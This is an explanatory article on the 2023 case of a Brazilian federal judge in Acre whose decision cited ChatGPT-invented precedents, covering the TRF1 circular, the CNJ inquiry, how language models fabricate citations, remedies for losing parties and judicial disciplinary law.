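# The 2023 case of a Brazilian federal judge's ChatGPT-invented precedents and the National Council of Justice's response

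## The decision, its discovery and the inquiry

In 2023 Jefferson Rodrigues, a federal judge in the Brazilian state of Acre, signed a decision that relied on nonexistent rulings of the Superior Court of Justice. The judge said a member of his staff had written the text with help from artificial intelligence. The tool was ChatGPT, a chatbot the American company OpenAI had released a year earlier. The losing side's lawyer noticed the false rulings and complained. In November 2023 the National Council of Justice (CNJ), the constitutional body that oversees Brazil's courts, confirmed that it was investigating the judge. It believed the case was the first of its kind in the country.

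### The courts and their overseers

Brazil has both state and federal courts. A federal judge of first instance sits alone and mostly tries lawsuits in which the federal government or one of its agencies is a party. Appeals from Acre go to the Federal Regional Court of the First Region (Tribunal Regional Federal da 1ª Região, or TRF1), which sits in Brasília and covers the Federal District and twelve states. Above it, the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) settles how judges nationwide should interpret federal law, so an STJ ruling on the point strongly supports a trial judge's decision.

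Brazil supervises judges' conduct separately from appeals. Each court has an inspectorate (*corregedoria*), and the TRF1's regional inspectorate oversees the first-instance federal judges of its region. The CNJ has a national inspectorate, always headed by a justice of the STJ, and its authority extends to every court except the Supreme Court. The CNJ can discipline judges and issue administrative rules, but it does not decide lawsuits, so only the courts can set aside a decision that rests on a false ruling. Whether the Acre decision stands is therefore a separate question from whether the judge who signed it is disciplined.

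A precedent is an earlier court ruling that a judge cites to justify deciding a later case the same way. A draft (*minuta*) is the text of a decision that staff prepare for the judge to review and sign. A hallucination is false content that a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, generates as if it were fact. An invented precedent is a citation to a ruling that does not exist, rather than a wrong description of a real one.

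### The draft and the complaint

The news agency AFP, whose journalists saw records of the case, reported "incorrect details on previous court cases and legal precedent" and past decisions wrongly attributed to the STJ. Taken literally, this could describe a milder error than invention, such as attributing another court's genuine ruling to the STJ. But Neri (2023), in *Judge allegedly invented thesis using ChatGPT*, a note for clients of a Brazilian law firm, wrote that the software had made up the case law. The head of the TRF1's inspectorate also wrote of nonexistent precedents, in a circular to the region's judges two weeks before the story reached the foreign press. His account is the most authoritative of the three because the complaint had gone to his office.

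According to Neri, the defeated lawyer spotted the problem and reported it to the regional inspectorate. Neri calls it a "fraud", but nobody has produced evidence that the judge or the staff member knew the rulings were false. Neri does not explain how the lawyer found out. It may not have been hard, because the STJ publishes its rulings in a database that anyone can search, and failing to find a cited ruling there would be a good reason to look further. The lawyer also had more to gain from checking than the person who prepared the draft or the judge who signed it, neither of whom had removed the false rulings.

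The published accounts do not identify the kind of lawsuit, the parties, the date of the decision or the number of false citations. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT supplied only case numbers and names or also passages of reasoning attributed to the STJ. The largest gap is what happened to the decision afterwards. The judge may have corrected it, the TRF1 may have overturned it on appeal, or it may still stand. Without the text, nobody can tell whether the conclusion depended on the false rulings or was supported by other grounds.

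### Circular 33/2023

The inspectorate responded publicly on 31 October 2023, when the regional inspector, Néviton Guedes, signed the Tribunal Regional Federal da 1ª Região's *Circular COGER 33/2023* (2023), addressed to the region's federal judges, their substitutes and their staff. One of the circular's nine considerations describes the incident. Guedes wrote that he had learned of a case in which a generative AI tool (software that produces new text on request), used to help draft a judicial act, had returned nonexistent precedents in a case-law search. He named no judge, court or lawsuit, and he mentioned ChatGPT only in a footnote, as an example of such tools alongside Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Later accounts, such as Neri's, link the case to Rodrigues, and the dates and description fit.

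Most of the circular is based on Resolution 332/2020, the CNJ's first rules on AI in the courts, which predate the general use of chatbots. Guedes relied on two provisions. One requires that any solution an AI system proposes go to the competent authority for analysis, and the other requires that systems which help to prepare judicial decisions allow the judge to supervise them. Guedes inferred from these that the judge has a duty to supervise, and he added that staff, interns and other collaborators must contribute to that supervision. His interpretation slightly extends the second provision, which sets a requirement for the design of software, to the people who use it.

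He then wrote that large language models are useful for revising texts and for other auxiliary work, but that their makers did not design them as safe sources of research and information. He added that they may give imprecise results about facts, places and people, or "hallucinate" unreliable information. He took his definition of hallucination from IBM's website, which describes a model that "perceives" patterns or objects that are not there. IBM wrote the definition to cover image recognition as well as chatbots, and it fits an invented court ruling only loosely. Another footnote discusses whether the correct Portuguese adjective is *generativa* or *gerativa*, which suggests how new the subject was to the circular's recipients.

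Guedes also raised the concern that users who type sensitive or sealed information into a chatbot may expose data the courts must protect, though this concern has no known connection with the Acre decision. Resolution 332/2020 calls for responsible disclosure of judicial data, and Brazil's general data protection law imposes additional duties.

The operative part has three elements:

- It reinforces the duties of caution, supervision and responsible disclosure of case data whenever AI helps to prepare a decision.
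- It recommends against searching for precedents with generative AI tools that are open and that the judiciary's oversight bodies have not approved.
- It warns that the competent judge is responsible for the use of AI in judicial services, with staff, interns and collaborators sharing in the task.

The recommendation is narrower than some summaries suggest. It concerns the search for precedents, so a clerk may still use ChatGPT to tidy the prose of a draft, which Guedes had just described as helpful. The TRF1 circular is also only a recommendation, with no penalty and no list of approved tools. It contains no express instruction for judges to look up every citation before they sign, although a duty to supervise would mean little if it did not cover that. In his last consideration, Guedes wrote that the court was studying how to make safe, institutional use of generative AI possible.

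### The judge's explanation

The matter became widely known two weeks later. On Monday 13 November 2023, the date given in The Star's *Brazil judge investigated for AI errors in ruling*, the CNJ confirmed that it was investigating Rodrigues and had summoned him to explain how he came to publish the decision. He had already offered one explanation in documents filed with the CNJ, which AFP quoted. AFP also reported that the council was giving him 15 days to provide another.

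According to AFP, the judge said that a "trusted advisor" had written the ruling with help from AI. He called it a "mere mistake" and blamed "the work overload facing judges." Neri gives nearly the same account, except that the judge said a civil servant had written part of the decision. If that is right, some of the text was the judge's own or came from elsewhere, and he would have had the working draft in front of him. In AFP's version, he may have done little more than sign the ruling. The judge's filings would resolve this, but the public has seen only translated fragments of them.

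In the AFP report, the "trusted advisor" is the person who used AI to write the ruling. The phrase probably translates *assessor*, the ordinary Portuguese title for a judge's legal aide, and Brazilian public service has a category of "positions of trust" for staff whom a superior picks personally. The phrase therefore most likely describes a job, but some outlets took it to describe the software. Byoviral, an aggregator that credited AFP, wrongly reported that Rodrigues had admitted using ChatGPT as a "trusted advisor".

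The mistake leaves out the staff member who, by Rodrigues's account, consulted the chatbot. It has the judge consulting and trusting the chatbot himself, rather than signing work that someone else had prepared. Whether the difference lessens his responsibility is a question for later. RT's *Judge under investigation for AI-authored ruling* includes the advisor, but it says the judge had "co-written" the decision with the advisor and AI, and had brushed off the error as the work of "one of his underlings". AFP's text attributes neither statement to him. He did point to the advisor's part in the drafting, but RT added the contemptuous word "underlings".

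The AFP report ended by saying that Brazil had no laws regulating the use of AI by judges. That was true of statutes, but the CNJ's own 2020 resolution was in force, and Guedes had based his circular on it.

### The inquiry and its outcome

It is unclear what the regional inspectorate did with the lawyer's complaint, apart from issuing the circular. Neri wrote on 12 December 2023 that "although the initial investigation was filed with" the inspectorate, the CNJ would now analyse the case. The "although" is odd, because it would be unsurprising for a complaint to go first to the regional office and then to the national one. The sentence makes more sense if "filed" is a literal translation of *arquivada*, which in Brazilian legal usage means that an authority has closed a case and archived it. In that case, the TRF1's inspectorate would have dropped the matter before the CNJ took it up. This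 is a guess based on one word in a translated note, and no other account confirms it.

When the CNJ opened its inquiry, it had plans for an AI tool of its own. In October 2023 the council's new president, Supreme Court justice Luís Roberto Barroso, disclosed that he had asked Amazon, Microsoft and Google for a "ChatGPT" for legal use. The tool would draw on the case law of Brazil's courts and draft decisions for a judge to review. *A inteligência artificial como uma ferramenta de auxílio da prestação jurisdicional*, a 2024 paper by Garcia from the judicial school of Rio de Janeiro, discusses this plan alongside the Acre case. Garcia argues that even a system fed only with real rulings could still produce nonexistent legal arguments, so a judge would have to review its output.

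The available sources do not report what happened in the inquiry after November 2023. If the 15 days ran from the day of the announcement, they ended on 28 November, but two weeks later Neri still described the CNJ's examination as yet to happen. Garcia described the council's investigation as ongoing, but relied on a news report of 13 November 2023 and gave no later information.

Early in 2023, before the Acre decision came to light, a petitioner asked the CNJ to forbid judges to use ChatGPT in preparing their decisions. The rapporteur, João Paulo Schoucair, refused an interim ban on 17 February 2023 because the petitioner had not offered even minimal evidence that anyone in the judiciary was using the tool. The full council unanimously rejected the petition on 21 June 2024. In that ruling, the CNJ's *Procedimento de Controle Administrativo* (2024), Schoucair again wrote that the petitioner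 had not demonstrated the use of ChatGPT in the Brazilian judiciary. The ruling does not mention the Acre case, although seven months earlier the CNJ had confirmed an investigation into that use of ChatGPT.

The two positions are less contradictory than they look, because Schoucair was describing only what one petitioner had proved in one case. He did not find that judges were not using ChatGPT, and he neither mentioned nor cleared Rodrigues. Still, the council itself had a documented example of such use and decided the petition without referring to it. The ruling therefore does not show whether the inquiry was still open in June 2024.

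Later writing does not report the investigation's outcome either. Tenório and Toledo discuss the case in *A validade da fundamentação das decisões judiciais*, which postdates the CNJ's new AI rules of March 2025. They quote Guedes's circular and mention an administrative investigation, but not its result. They are cautious even about the basic facts, writing that a federal judge "would have" prepared the decision with a chatbot, in the conditional that Brazilian writers use for unproven allegations, and that the AI had "possibly" invented the precedent. They also refer to one nonexistent precedent, while other accounts report several.

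The public record contains no outcome of the inquiry from either the CNJ or the TRF1. The council may have closed the case, punished the judge or left the matter unresolved, and the available evidence does not make any of these more likely than the others.

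## How a chatbot invents precedents and what they do to a judgment

ChatGPT could produce false STJ rulings for the Acre draft without any connection to the court's records. It runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. From the text so far, the model calculates a probability for every token, or short piece of text, that might come next. The software adds one of the likelier tokens and repeats the calculation, hundreds of times for an answer of a few paragraphs.

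A model's calculation makes its output resemble the text it was trained on, but does not guarantee that a citation is correct. Cardoso (2026), a federal judge, writes in *O dever de fundamentação e o uso de inteligência artificial* that a model generates "what is probable, not what is necessarily justified". This description is more accurate than the example Tenório and Toledo borrow of a calculator, which receives 2 + 2 and returns 4. Their comparison is misleading for citations because a calculator's rules guarantee the right answer.

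### Why the citation looks right

The citation below is a made-up example. Its number is far above the STJ's numbering, which had reached about 2.2 million by 2025, and "Fulano de Tal" is the Brazilian equivalent of "John Doe."

> REsp 9.999.999/AC, Rel. Min. Fulano de Tal, Second Panel, decided 14 March 2019. ADMINISTRATIVE LAW. REQUEST UNANSWERED BY FEDERAL AGENCY. TIME LIMIT FOR SUING SUSPENDED. APPEAL DISMISSED.

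"REsp" is a special appeal (*recurso especial*), the main route to the STJ. "AC" stands for Acre, the state the case came from, "Rel. Min." introduces the reporting judge, and the words in capitals begin the summary at the top of every STJ ruling. Brazilian legal writing contains enormous numbers of citations in this form, so a model learns it very well. The model will almost certainly follow "REsp" with a number, a slash and two letters, and "AC" is more likely if the user has mentioned Acre. It then adds the name of a justice after "Rel. Min.", probably one who hears that kind of dispute, and a date on which that justice could have sat.

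Each part of the citation is plausible, but no step in the model's calculation checks whether the parts belong together. The case number, which ties a citation to one lawsuit, is the hardest part to predict from patterns because almost any digit could follow the last. A model may reproduce a famous ruling's number correctly because thousands of documents repeat it. For an obscure ruling it has few examples to draw on, but the output is worded just as confidently.

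An invented precedent's summary is more misleading than its case number. The user's request describes the dispute, so the chatbot's most likely continuation is a holding that settles it. An invented precedent therefore tends to fit the case better than a real one, which another court wrote about different facts.

The way a user phrases a request can make a chatbot more likely to invent precedents. In the procedure that Tenório and Toledo recommend, the judge first decides the outcome and then asks the chatbot to help write the reasons. This order leaves the decision to the judge, but it also means asking the chatbot to support a fixed conclusion. The chatbot can produce that support even if no court has ever provided it. The procedure therefore relies heavily on a later step, in which the judge reviews the text and removes hallucinations.

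### What a search of real rulings corrects

In 2023 the ordinary version of ChatGPT usually answered without searching for documents. Many current chatbots and legal research tools search first and put the documents they find into the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When the input contains a real ruling, the model will most likely copy its citation from that ruling, including the case number. Developers can also block any citation that does not match a retrieved document.

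This prevents much of the invention but leaves other errors. The search may miss the relevant ruling or return one on a related but different question. If it finds nothing useful, a model without such a block can still invent a precedent. Even when the search finds the right ruling, the model may present an argument the court described only to reject as the court's own view. Garcia warned that real rulings going into the CNJ's planned tool do not guarantee real legal arguments coming out, and the same applies here.

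Better-worded prompts are no substitute for a search. Tenório and Toledo mention retrieval in a long list of techniques, but the ones they single out for judges are giving the model examples, asking it to reason step by step, having it explore several lines of argument, and telling it to take the role of a judge. These may well improve the structure of a draft, but they don't provide the model with the STJ's actual decisions.

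### Three faults, three checks

An invented precedent is a cited ruling that does not exist. A citation can also be faulty because the ruling exists but does not support the claim, or because it once supported the claim but has since lost its force, after a higher court overturned it or the STJ changed its position.

In Reclamation 78.890, a case from Bahia, Supreme Court justice Cristiano Zanin listed citations of nonexistent rulings separately from false statements about the content of two real texts, a binding summary of case law and a Supreme Court ruling. He concluded from these errors and an office program's watermark on the pages that the lawyer had possibly used AI. *Inteligencia Artificial e Advocacia* (2025), a text from IAB Nacional, the national institute of Brazilian lawyers, quotes his decision. A reclamation typically alleges that some authority has disobeyed a Supreme Court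 decision, so the claim has no basis if that decision does not exist.

The made-up citation above shows what a checker would do:

1. *Does it exist?* The checker looks up REsp 9.999.999 in the STJ's public database and finds nothing, which ends the matter. A lower number would need more care. The STJ numbers its appeals in sequence, so a plausible number chosen at random may well belong to a real appeal about something else. The state, reporting judge, panel and date all have to match too.
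2. *Does it support the claim?* Suppose a real ruling did have these details. The checker opens the full text and looks for the reason that decided the appeal. If the court suspended the time limit because the claimant was a child, the ruling does not help someone whose only point is that an agency never replied.
3. *Is it still good law?* Suppose the 2019 ruling did turn on the agency's silence. The checker then looks for later decisions on the same point, above all those in which the STJ fixed one answer for a whole class of repeated appeals. If the court went the other way in 2022, the citation is accurate and of no use.

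A clerk can check in a few minutes whether a precedent exists. The other two checks require legal knowledge, and lawyers were failing them long before chatbots existed.

### False citations from lawyers

Brazilian courts have repeatedly caught false citations in lawyers' filings since 2025. Rodrigo Badaró, a member of the CNJ, collected several examples in a newspaper article. According to Badaró (2025), in *Ética e bom senso no uso da IA no Judiciário*, a criminal chamber of the Paraná state court refused in April 2025 to hear an appeal whose grounds contained 43 references to nonexistent rulings. (Some of the 43 may repeat the same ruling.)

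At the STJ, Justice Rogerio Schietti Cruz examined a habeas corpus petition for a man under investigation for drug trafficking in Minas Gerais. Correio da Manhã's *STJ identifica citações falsas de IA em habeas corpus* (2026) reports errors in all 16 of the defence's citations of rulings, such as the wrong reporting judge, the wrong panel or passages that were not in the decision. Several of these could equally be garbled citations of real rulings, although the newspaper calls them nonexistent. Such errors are also to be expected from a model that fills in a citation part by part. The lawyer admitted "occasional" use of AI and said he had reviewed the text. Schietti did not accept this explanation, given that all 16 citations were faulty. He wrote that using AI in legal practice does not in itself deserve censure, but that professionals must still check what they sign.

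Schietti still considered the merits because the man was in pre-trial detention, but for the time being he refused to release him. He asked the bar association to assess the lawyer's conduct. In Paraná, by contrast, the court did not hear the appeal, so the lawyer's failure to check the precedents may have harmed the person the appeal was meant to help.

In three cases from the summer and autumn of 2026, courts differed on who should bear the penalty. A labour court in Cuiabá penalised the lawyer for bad-faith litigation after she presented false case law and a false quotation from a legal scholar (Freitas, 2026, *Advogada é condenada por usar jurisprudência falsa gerada por IA*). The regional labour court in Sergipe fined the company whose lawyer had used AI (Souto, 2026, *TRT multa empresa após advogada usar IA e inventar precedentes judiciais*). A Mato Grosso panel likewise fined the party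 (MidiaNews, 2026, *TJ-MT multa autor de ação após uso de precedente inventado por IA*).

These cases show that invented precedents were still reaching Brazilian courts three years after the Acre decision, but not how often current models invent them. The courts' findings include only the false citations that somebody noticed, nobody has counted the filings in which AI produced accurate ones, and the published accounts do not identify the model. A lawyer in 2026 may have misused a tool with a search function, or used an old or cheap one without it. Measuring an error rate would require putting a fixed set of legal questions to named models, with and without search, and checking every citation for each of the three faults. Even then, a rate measured on American case law might not hold for the STJ's.

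### When the citation is the judge's

When a lawyer cites a false precedent, the opponent has every reason to attack it and the judge has a duty to assess it. It has no effect on the decision unless the judge adopts it. When a judge cites one, it has the authority of the signed decision from the start. The winner has no motive to question it. The loser may reasonably assume that the court looked up its own authorities, and has only a short time to discover otherwise. Appeal judges might notice, but only if there is an appeal, and they may resolve it on another point without checking the citation.

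An invented precedent in a lawyer's filing can also end up in a judgment. Schietti warned that false information in a filing can mislead the court, and the Mato Grosso panel gave the same reason for its fine. A judge who copies an invented precedent from a petition signs the same false statement as one whose aide got it from a chatbot. Badaró writes that in REsp 2207929/MG the STJ pointed out the use of nonexistent precedents, but he does not specify whether a lawyer or the lower court had cited them. The context does not settle this, because he mentions the ruling in a passage on mistakes outside the legal profession, but the same sentence goes on to Zanin's case, where the mistake was a lawyer's.

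A false citation in a judgment can also spread, because courts publish their decisions and research tools index them. A later search may then return a genuine judgment that quotes a nonexistent STJ ruling. A lawyer who cites that judgment is citing a real decision, and the only way to find the error is to trace the quoted ruling back to the STJ's own database.

### The duty to give reasons

Article 93, IX, of the Brazilian Constitution requires every judicial decision to contain reasons and makes a decision without them void. Article 489, §1, of the Code of Civil Procedure lists decisions that do not count as reasoned, including those that leave unanswered an argument that could change the result and those whose reasons would fit any case. Item V, the closest to the present problem, covers a decision that invokes a precedent without identifying the precedent's grounds or showing that the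 case falls under them.

From this, one can argue simply that a decision citing a nonexistent ruling is void, because a decision without reasons is void and a nonexistent ruling is not a reason.

Tenório and Toledo start from a safe distinction between a decision's authority, which comes from the judge's competence, and its validity, which comes from its reasons. On this view, a judge who signs a chatbot's draft gives it authority but does not make it valid. A decision that is "void" in this sense still binds the parties until a court annuls it.

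The claim that citing a nonexistent ruling gives no reason for a decision is also fairly strong, because nobody can identify the grounds of a ruling that no court gave. The Supreme Court held in 2010, in the ruling known as Theme 339, that the Constitution requires reasons, even brief ones, but does not require them to be correct. A defender of the decision could therefore call the false citation just another incorrect reason. But a losing party can read and rebut an incorrect argument, which is impossible with a ruling that has no text. If the draft also set out the supposed ruling's reasoning, that reasoning might survive as the judge's own, without the STJ's authority.

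The argument fails at its last step, because a judge who cites an invented precedent may also have given other reasons. Item V concerns a decision that *merely* invokes a precedent. The sensible test is to remove the citation and read what remains. In the illustration, the judge might also have interpreted the statute on time limits and found from the file that the agency never replied. Those reasons can support the result without the citation. If the judge offered only the citation on the time limit, the decision has no valid reason on the point that decided the case, and the claim that it is void is strong. Harder cases fall in between, such as one where the judge wrongly believed that the invented ruling was binding and gave the other reasons little thought.

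A better argument for annulment is that an invented precedent is evidence that nobody read the draft closely, and if the same chatbot wrote the rest, the remaining reasons are suspect too. Cardoso calls this danger apparent algorithmic reasoning, meaning orderly, even technically correct text with no real deliberation behind it. He argues that such a decision breaches article 489 however well it reads. But a lack of deliberation is hard to prove because deliberation leaves few traces. A judgment that a busy judge wrote without a chatbot could also fail this standard.

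A small-claims appeal panel in the Federal District has partly accepted this argument. On 5 September 2025 it annulled two judgments that carried a notice about the use of AI. In one case, reported as TJDFT's *Acórdão Nº 2040029*, the notice stated in large red letters that a human had checked everything the AI produced, but that errors remained possible because the technology was at an early stage. The panel raised the issue without a request from any party and unanimously found that the judgment did not clearly show human reasoning or an individual assessment of the evidence.

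In the other case, TJDFT's *Acórdão Nº 2040194*, the lower court had ordered a bank to refund R$ 8,678.58 to a customer who had fallen for a telephone scam. The majority annulled the judgment because it thought the notice distanced the judge from responsibility and raised doubt about whether anyone had examined the case. The third judge would have ruled for the bank on the merits. Her opinion does not discuss AI and describes the reporting judge as voting to uphold the judgment, so she may have written it before the panel took up the notice.

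Neither ruling identifies an invented precedent or any other specific error, which limits their use as authority for a case like Acre's. They also have the uncomfortable consequence that a judge who discloses the use of AI and admits that it can err may have the judgment overturned, while one who keeps quiet may not. Badaró makes a more relevant remark about Maranhão, where an inspectorate was looking into a judge's heavy use of AI. He writes that some of the judgments were *reformadas* for lack of reasons or for applying nonexistent precedents. Strictly, the word means that the appeal court changed the result rather than annulling the judgment and ordering a new one.

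### What the losing party can do

The quickest remedy in an ordinary civil case is a motion for clarification, filed with the same judge within five working days. Tenório and Toledo note that it covers missing or deficient reasons. The judge can delete a citation that the decision did not depend on, or supply the missing reasoning. The motion is less likely to succeed when the invented precedent was the whole basis of the decision, because the judge would have to abandon the result.

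A party can appeal to other judges, normally within 15 working days, and ask them to annul the decision for lack of reasons, reverse it as wrong, or both. Under article 1.013, §3, of the Code, a court that annuls a judgment for lack of reasons must decide the merits itself if the case is ready for judgment. The Federal District panel instead sent the Banco Inter case back for a new judgment.

In ordinary proceedings, a party can appeal further to the STJ on questions of federal law, including breach of article 489, but the STJ does not re-examine the evidence. Cardoso points out that the court's review depends on the quality of the reasons it receives, so a poorly reasoned decision is also harder to appeal.

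Once the time for appeals has passed, the usual route is an action to set aside the final judgment, generally within two years. The Code allows this only on a closed list of grounds, which does not include a court's citation of a nonexistent ruling. The claimant would have to argue that the decision plainly violated a legal rule, such as the duty to give reasons, and would again have to show that the result depended on the false citation. The Mato Grosso case of September 2026 was an action of this type, but there the person attacking the final judgment had cited the invented precedents.

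## Who answers for an invented precedent

The losing party's remedies do not affect the judge, who answers to an inspectorate under a different test. A judicial error is a mistake about the law, the evidence or the procedure, and appeal judges correct it. A disciplinary fault is a breach of a judge's professional duties, such as diligence or impartiality, and can lead to punishment. One decision can involve both, but an error alone is not a fault. If judges could lose their posts for being wrong, they would have a strong reason to decide as their superiors wished.

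Article 41 of Brazil's 1979 organic law of the judiciary bars punishing a judge for the content of a decision, except in cases of "impropriety or excess of language". Whether a judge can be punished for an invented precedent therefore depends largely on whether it counts as part of the decision's content or as evidence of the judge's carelessness.

### From complaint to penalty

*Manual de orientações para procedimentos disciplinares da Corregedoria* (Salomão, Port and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure at the national inspectorate. Anyone may report a judge. The national inspector closes the complaint at once if it merely attacks a judicial decision or lacks evidence. Otherwise he may pass it to the judge's own court or give the judge 15 days to provide information. If there are strong signs of a fault, the judge has 15 days to file a preliminary defence. The inspector can then close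 the case, investigate further, offer a settlement or ask the full council to open a disciplinary proceeding. If the council agrees, one of its members gathers the evidence and the full council acquits or punishes the judge.

The CNJ gave Rodrigues 15 days, which is consistent with either of the early stages, so in November 2023 he was probably not yet facing a disciplinary proceeding in the strict sense. When courts close a preliminary inquiry, they must also tell the national inspectorate, whose staff check whether the inquiry was adequate. If the TRF1 did drop the lawyer's complaint, the case could have reached the CNJ that way. The council normally has five years from the day the court learned of the facts to open a proceeding. The TRF1 knew by 31 October 2023, the date of its circular, so the five years will end no later than October 2028.

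In 2024, the penalties were a warning, censure, compulsory transfer, suspension on reduced pay (*disponibilidade*), compulsory retirement on reduced pay, and dismissal. Warnings and censure apply only to first-instance judges, such as Rodrigues. Rules from March 2024 allow a settlement instead for minor faults. The judge may have to repair the harm, take at least 40 hours of courses, or deliver up to 50% more judgments or hearings for six months to a year. Requiring more output would be poorly suited to a judge who blamed overwork for an unchecked draft.

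### The argument for negligence

The case against a judge in Rodrigues's position has four steps:

1. The judge signed the decision.
2. A judge who signs a decision vouches for having reviewed it.
3. A review would have found the false rulings.
4. The judge therefore failed to review the decision, or reviewed it carelessly, and was negligent.

Rodrigues blamed an advisor's draft and the workload, and called the result a mere mistake. None of this puts the signature in doubt.

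Delegation affects what a judge's signature means. Galf (2026) points out in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* that judges already worked closely with their assistants before generative AI. A signature therefore cannot mean that the judge personally researched every line, but it can still mean that the judge adopts the text and has taken reasonable steps to make sure it is true. What counts as reasonable depends on what the judge knew. A judge who had long relied on an aide's careful research and did not know the aide was using a chatbot has a better excuse than one who knew. The published fragments of Rodrigues's defence do not show when he found out.

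Fabiana Alves Rodrigues, a federal judge in Guarulhos, São Paulo, told Galf that she knows each assistant's weaknesses when they write the text themselves, but AI text may look good and be invented. She discourages her staff from using AI and asks them to tell her when they do, and for what purpose. Giving such an instruction takes almost no effort, and according to *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), first-instance judges in Brazil run their own offices with considerable autonomy. A judge who gave no such instruction is therefore partly to blame for not knowing that staff used AI.

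The advisor may share the fault. In its circular after the incident, the Tribunal Regional Federal da 1ª Região told staff that they must contribute to supervision, a duty it inferred from rules in force since 2020. But the CNJ normally leaves staff discipline to the local court and steps in only exceptionally, for example when the employee's conduct is connected with a judge's breach of duty. No published account reports any action against Rodrigues's advisor.

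A search of the STJ's database would have exposed the false rulings, but a judge who only read the draft for sense might well have missed them, because an invented precedent usually reads well and suits the case. The argument that a review would have found them therefore depends on whether a reasonable review in 2023 included looking up the citations. No rule expressly required this. The CNJ's 2025 rules make the judge "fully responsible" for the information in a decision, as the news site Itabira Online reported, but they came too late for the Acre case. That leaves the general duty of prudence and diligence in the judges' code of ethics, which more easily supports a duty to check a citation when the decision rests on it than when it is a passing reference.

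Good faith is a defense against an accusation of fraud, which nobody has substantiated here, but not against one of negligence, since careless people usually believe what they sign. It could still reasonably reduce the penalty.

### Whether judges have time to check

Overwork is the most sympathetic of the defences, and a rough calculation can test it. Ferrari, a federal judge who helped to draft the CNJ's 2025 rules, and her co-authors put the average Brazilian judge's output at more than 2,000 closed cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day. Suppose that each ruling cites five precedents and that it takes three minutes to look one up:

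8.6 rulings × 5 citations × 3 minutes = 129 minutes a day

This is more than a quarter of an eight-hour day, and it excludes the interlocutory rulings that judges issue while a case is under way. Three minutes is enough to confirm that a ruling exists but not to read it. The numbers of citations and minutes are assumptions, and the national average may not describe Rodrigues's court. Still, the estimate suggests that a duty to look up every citation personally would be very hard to meet.

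Judges can shorten the work considerably. The shares and times below are again assumptions.

| Who checks what | Assumption | Judge's time per day |
|---|---|---|
| The judge looks up every citation | 43 citations, 3 minutes each | 129 minutes |
| The judge looks up citations only in AI-assisted drafts | One draft in three | 43 minutes |
| The judge looks up only citations new to the office | One citation in five | 26 minutes |
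| Staff look up each ruling and attach a link, which the judge opens | 20 seconds each | 14 minutes |

A judge who checks only AI-assisted drafts has to know which ones they are. *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reports CNJ data showing that only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use of AI. This suggests that disclosure is not yet a habit in the courts, although the figure does not measure what aides tell their judges. A judge's assistant in Minas Gerais told Galf that the office still used private tools such as ChatGPT without reporting it, even though the state court had launched its own AI tool. The court's tool records the judge, the case and the prompts, so an inspectorate could later reconstruct what happened, but it has no such log for a private chatbot.

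Checking only new citations suits repetitive lawsuits, in which an office reuses the same paragraphs, but a false ruling that gets into the template will reappear in every later decision that uses it. Having staff attach links saves time for the judge but not for the office as a whole.

Another difficulty with the workload defence is that a busy office that uses a chatbot presumably saves time on drafting and can spend some of it on checking. At the assumed rate, looking up the citations in the Acre decision would have taken about a quarter of an hour. Rodrigues could reply that he did not know which of the day's decisions needed checking, but that is a reason for a judge to ask. Overwork is therefore a better argument for reducing the penalty than for waiving it.

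### How the CNJ has treated similar conduct

The CNJ's own rulings gave Rodrigues a better defence than overwork. On 19 September 2023, less than two months before it confirmed the Acre inquiry, the full council decided four proceedings against judges who had granted injunctions with text identical to parts of other judges' decisions. The council examined whether outsiders had influenced the judges, found no proof, and unanimously acquitted them. The CNJ (2023) explained in its case-law bulletin that copying and pasting does not in itself breach a judge's ethical duties, because Brazilian law allows judges to adopt someone else's reasons. It added that issuing a decision with no direct relation to the case may be reprehensible, but cannot be punished unless it involves impropriety or excessive language, even if the decision is void.

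A judge who cites an invented precedent cannot rely on the point about adopting someone else's reasons, since a nonexistent ruling has no reasons to adopt. The point about void decisions helps that judge a great deal because, taken at face value, it protects judges who sign badly defective decisions, as long as nobody can show outside influence or some other impropriety.

The national inspector, Mauro Campbell Marques, took a similar view in CNJ's *Reclamação Disciplinar 0005093-31.2024.2.00.0000* (2024). A lawyer had accused three appeal judges in Mato Grosso of colluding with the other side's lawyer. Campbell found no evidence of this and closed the complaint, writing that anyone who objects to a supposed judicial error must use the appeals that procedural law provides. He allowed exceptions where the judge acted in bad faith, or where the decision is so aberrant that a breach of duty is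 apparent, or the context makes one apparent. He added that a difference over how to interpret the law does not alone make a decision aberrant.

An invented precedent is a false statement about what another court did, which anyone can check, rather than a disagreement over interpretation. This is a good argument for applying the exception to it, although neither the 2023 acquittals nor Campbell's decision involved an invented precedent.

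Other rulings, which Salomão and colleagues collected, are less favourable to a careless judge. In 2024 the council opened a proceeding on the ground that judicial independence cannot shield imprudent conduct, and said it was examining how the judges had acted, not what they had decided. But in the same opinion it looked for outside factors that pointed to an illegitimate purpose. In a 2020 case from Ceará, a judge had delegated work he was supposed to do himself. The council called this "outsourcing" and treated it as a sign of carelessness. That description could also fit a judge who signs an unread draft. However, the Ceará judge had also taken part in a scheme to sell release orders for prisoners, and the council imposed compulsory retirement for all of his conduct.

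A February 2024 ruling on a federal judge in São Paulo state is more useful, because the published summary mentions no bribe. The council replaced his warning with a 180-day suspension on reduced pay. He had delayed cases, disobeyed higher courts and repeatedly issued decisions without proper legal reasons. Poor reasoning can therefore contribute to a disciplinary fault without corruption, at least when it is repeated and comes with other breaches. The Acre inquiry, as far as anyone has reported, concerned one decision. The most promising charge against Rodrigues would have been failure to supervise his office, since a charge based on the text alone would conflict directly with article 41.

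### Other judges investigated over AI

Later cases do not settle the matter, because none has led to a reported penalty for using AI. The case under investigation in Maranhão comes closest to a pattern of neglect. According to Badaró, the judge's average output rose from 80 judgments a month to 969. Over 21 working days, that is about 46 a day, or roughly one every ten minutes. At the rates assumed above, looking up the citations alone would take more than eleven hours a day. Repetitive lawsuits might explain part of the increase, but the volume is still evidence of how the judge worked, which a single false citation is not. The state inspectorate was still investigating when Badaró wrote in May 2025.

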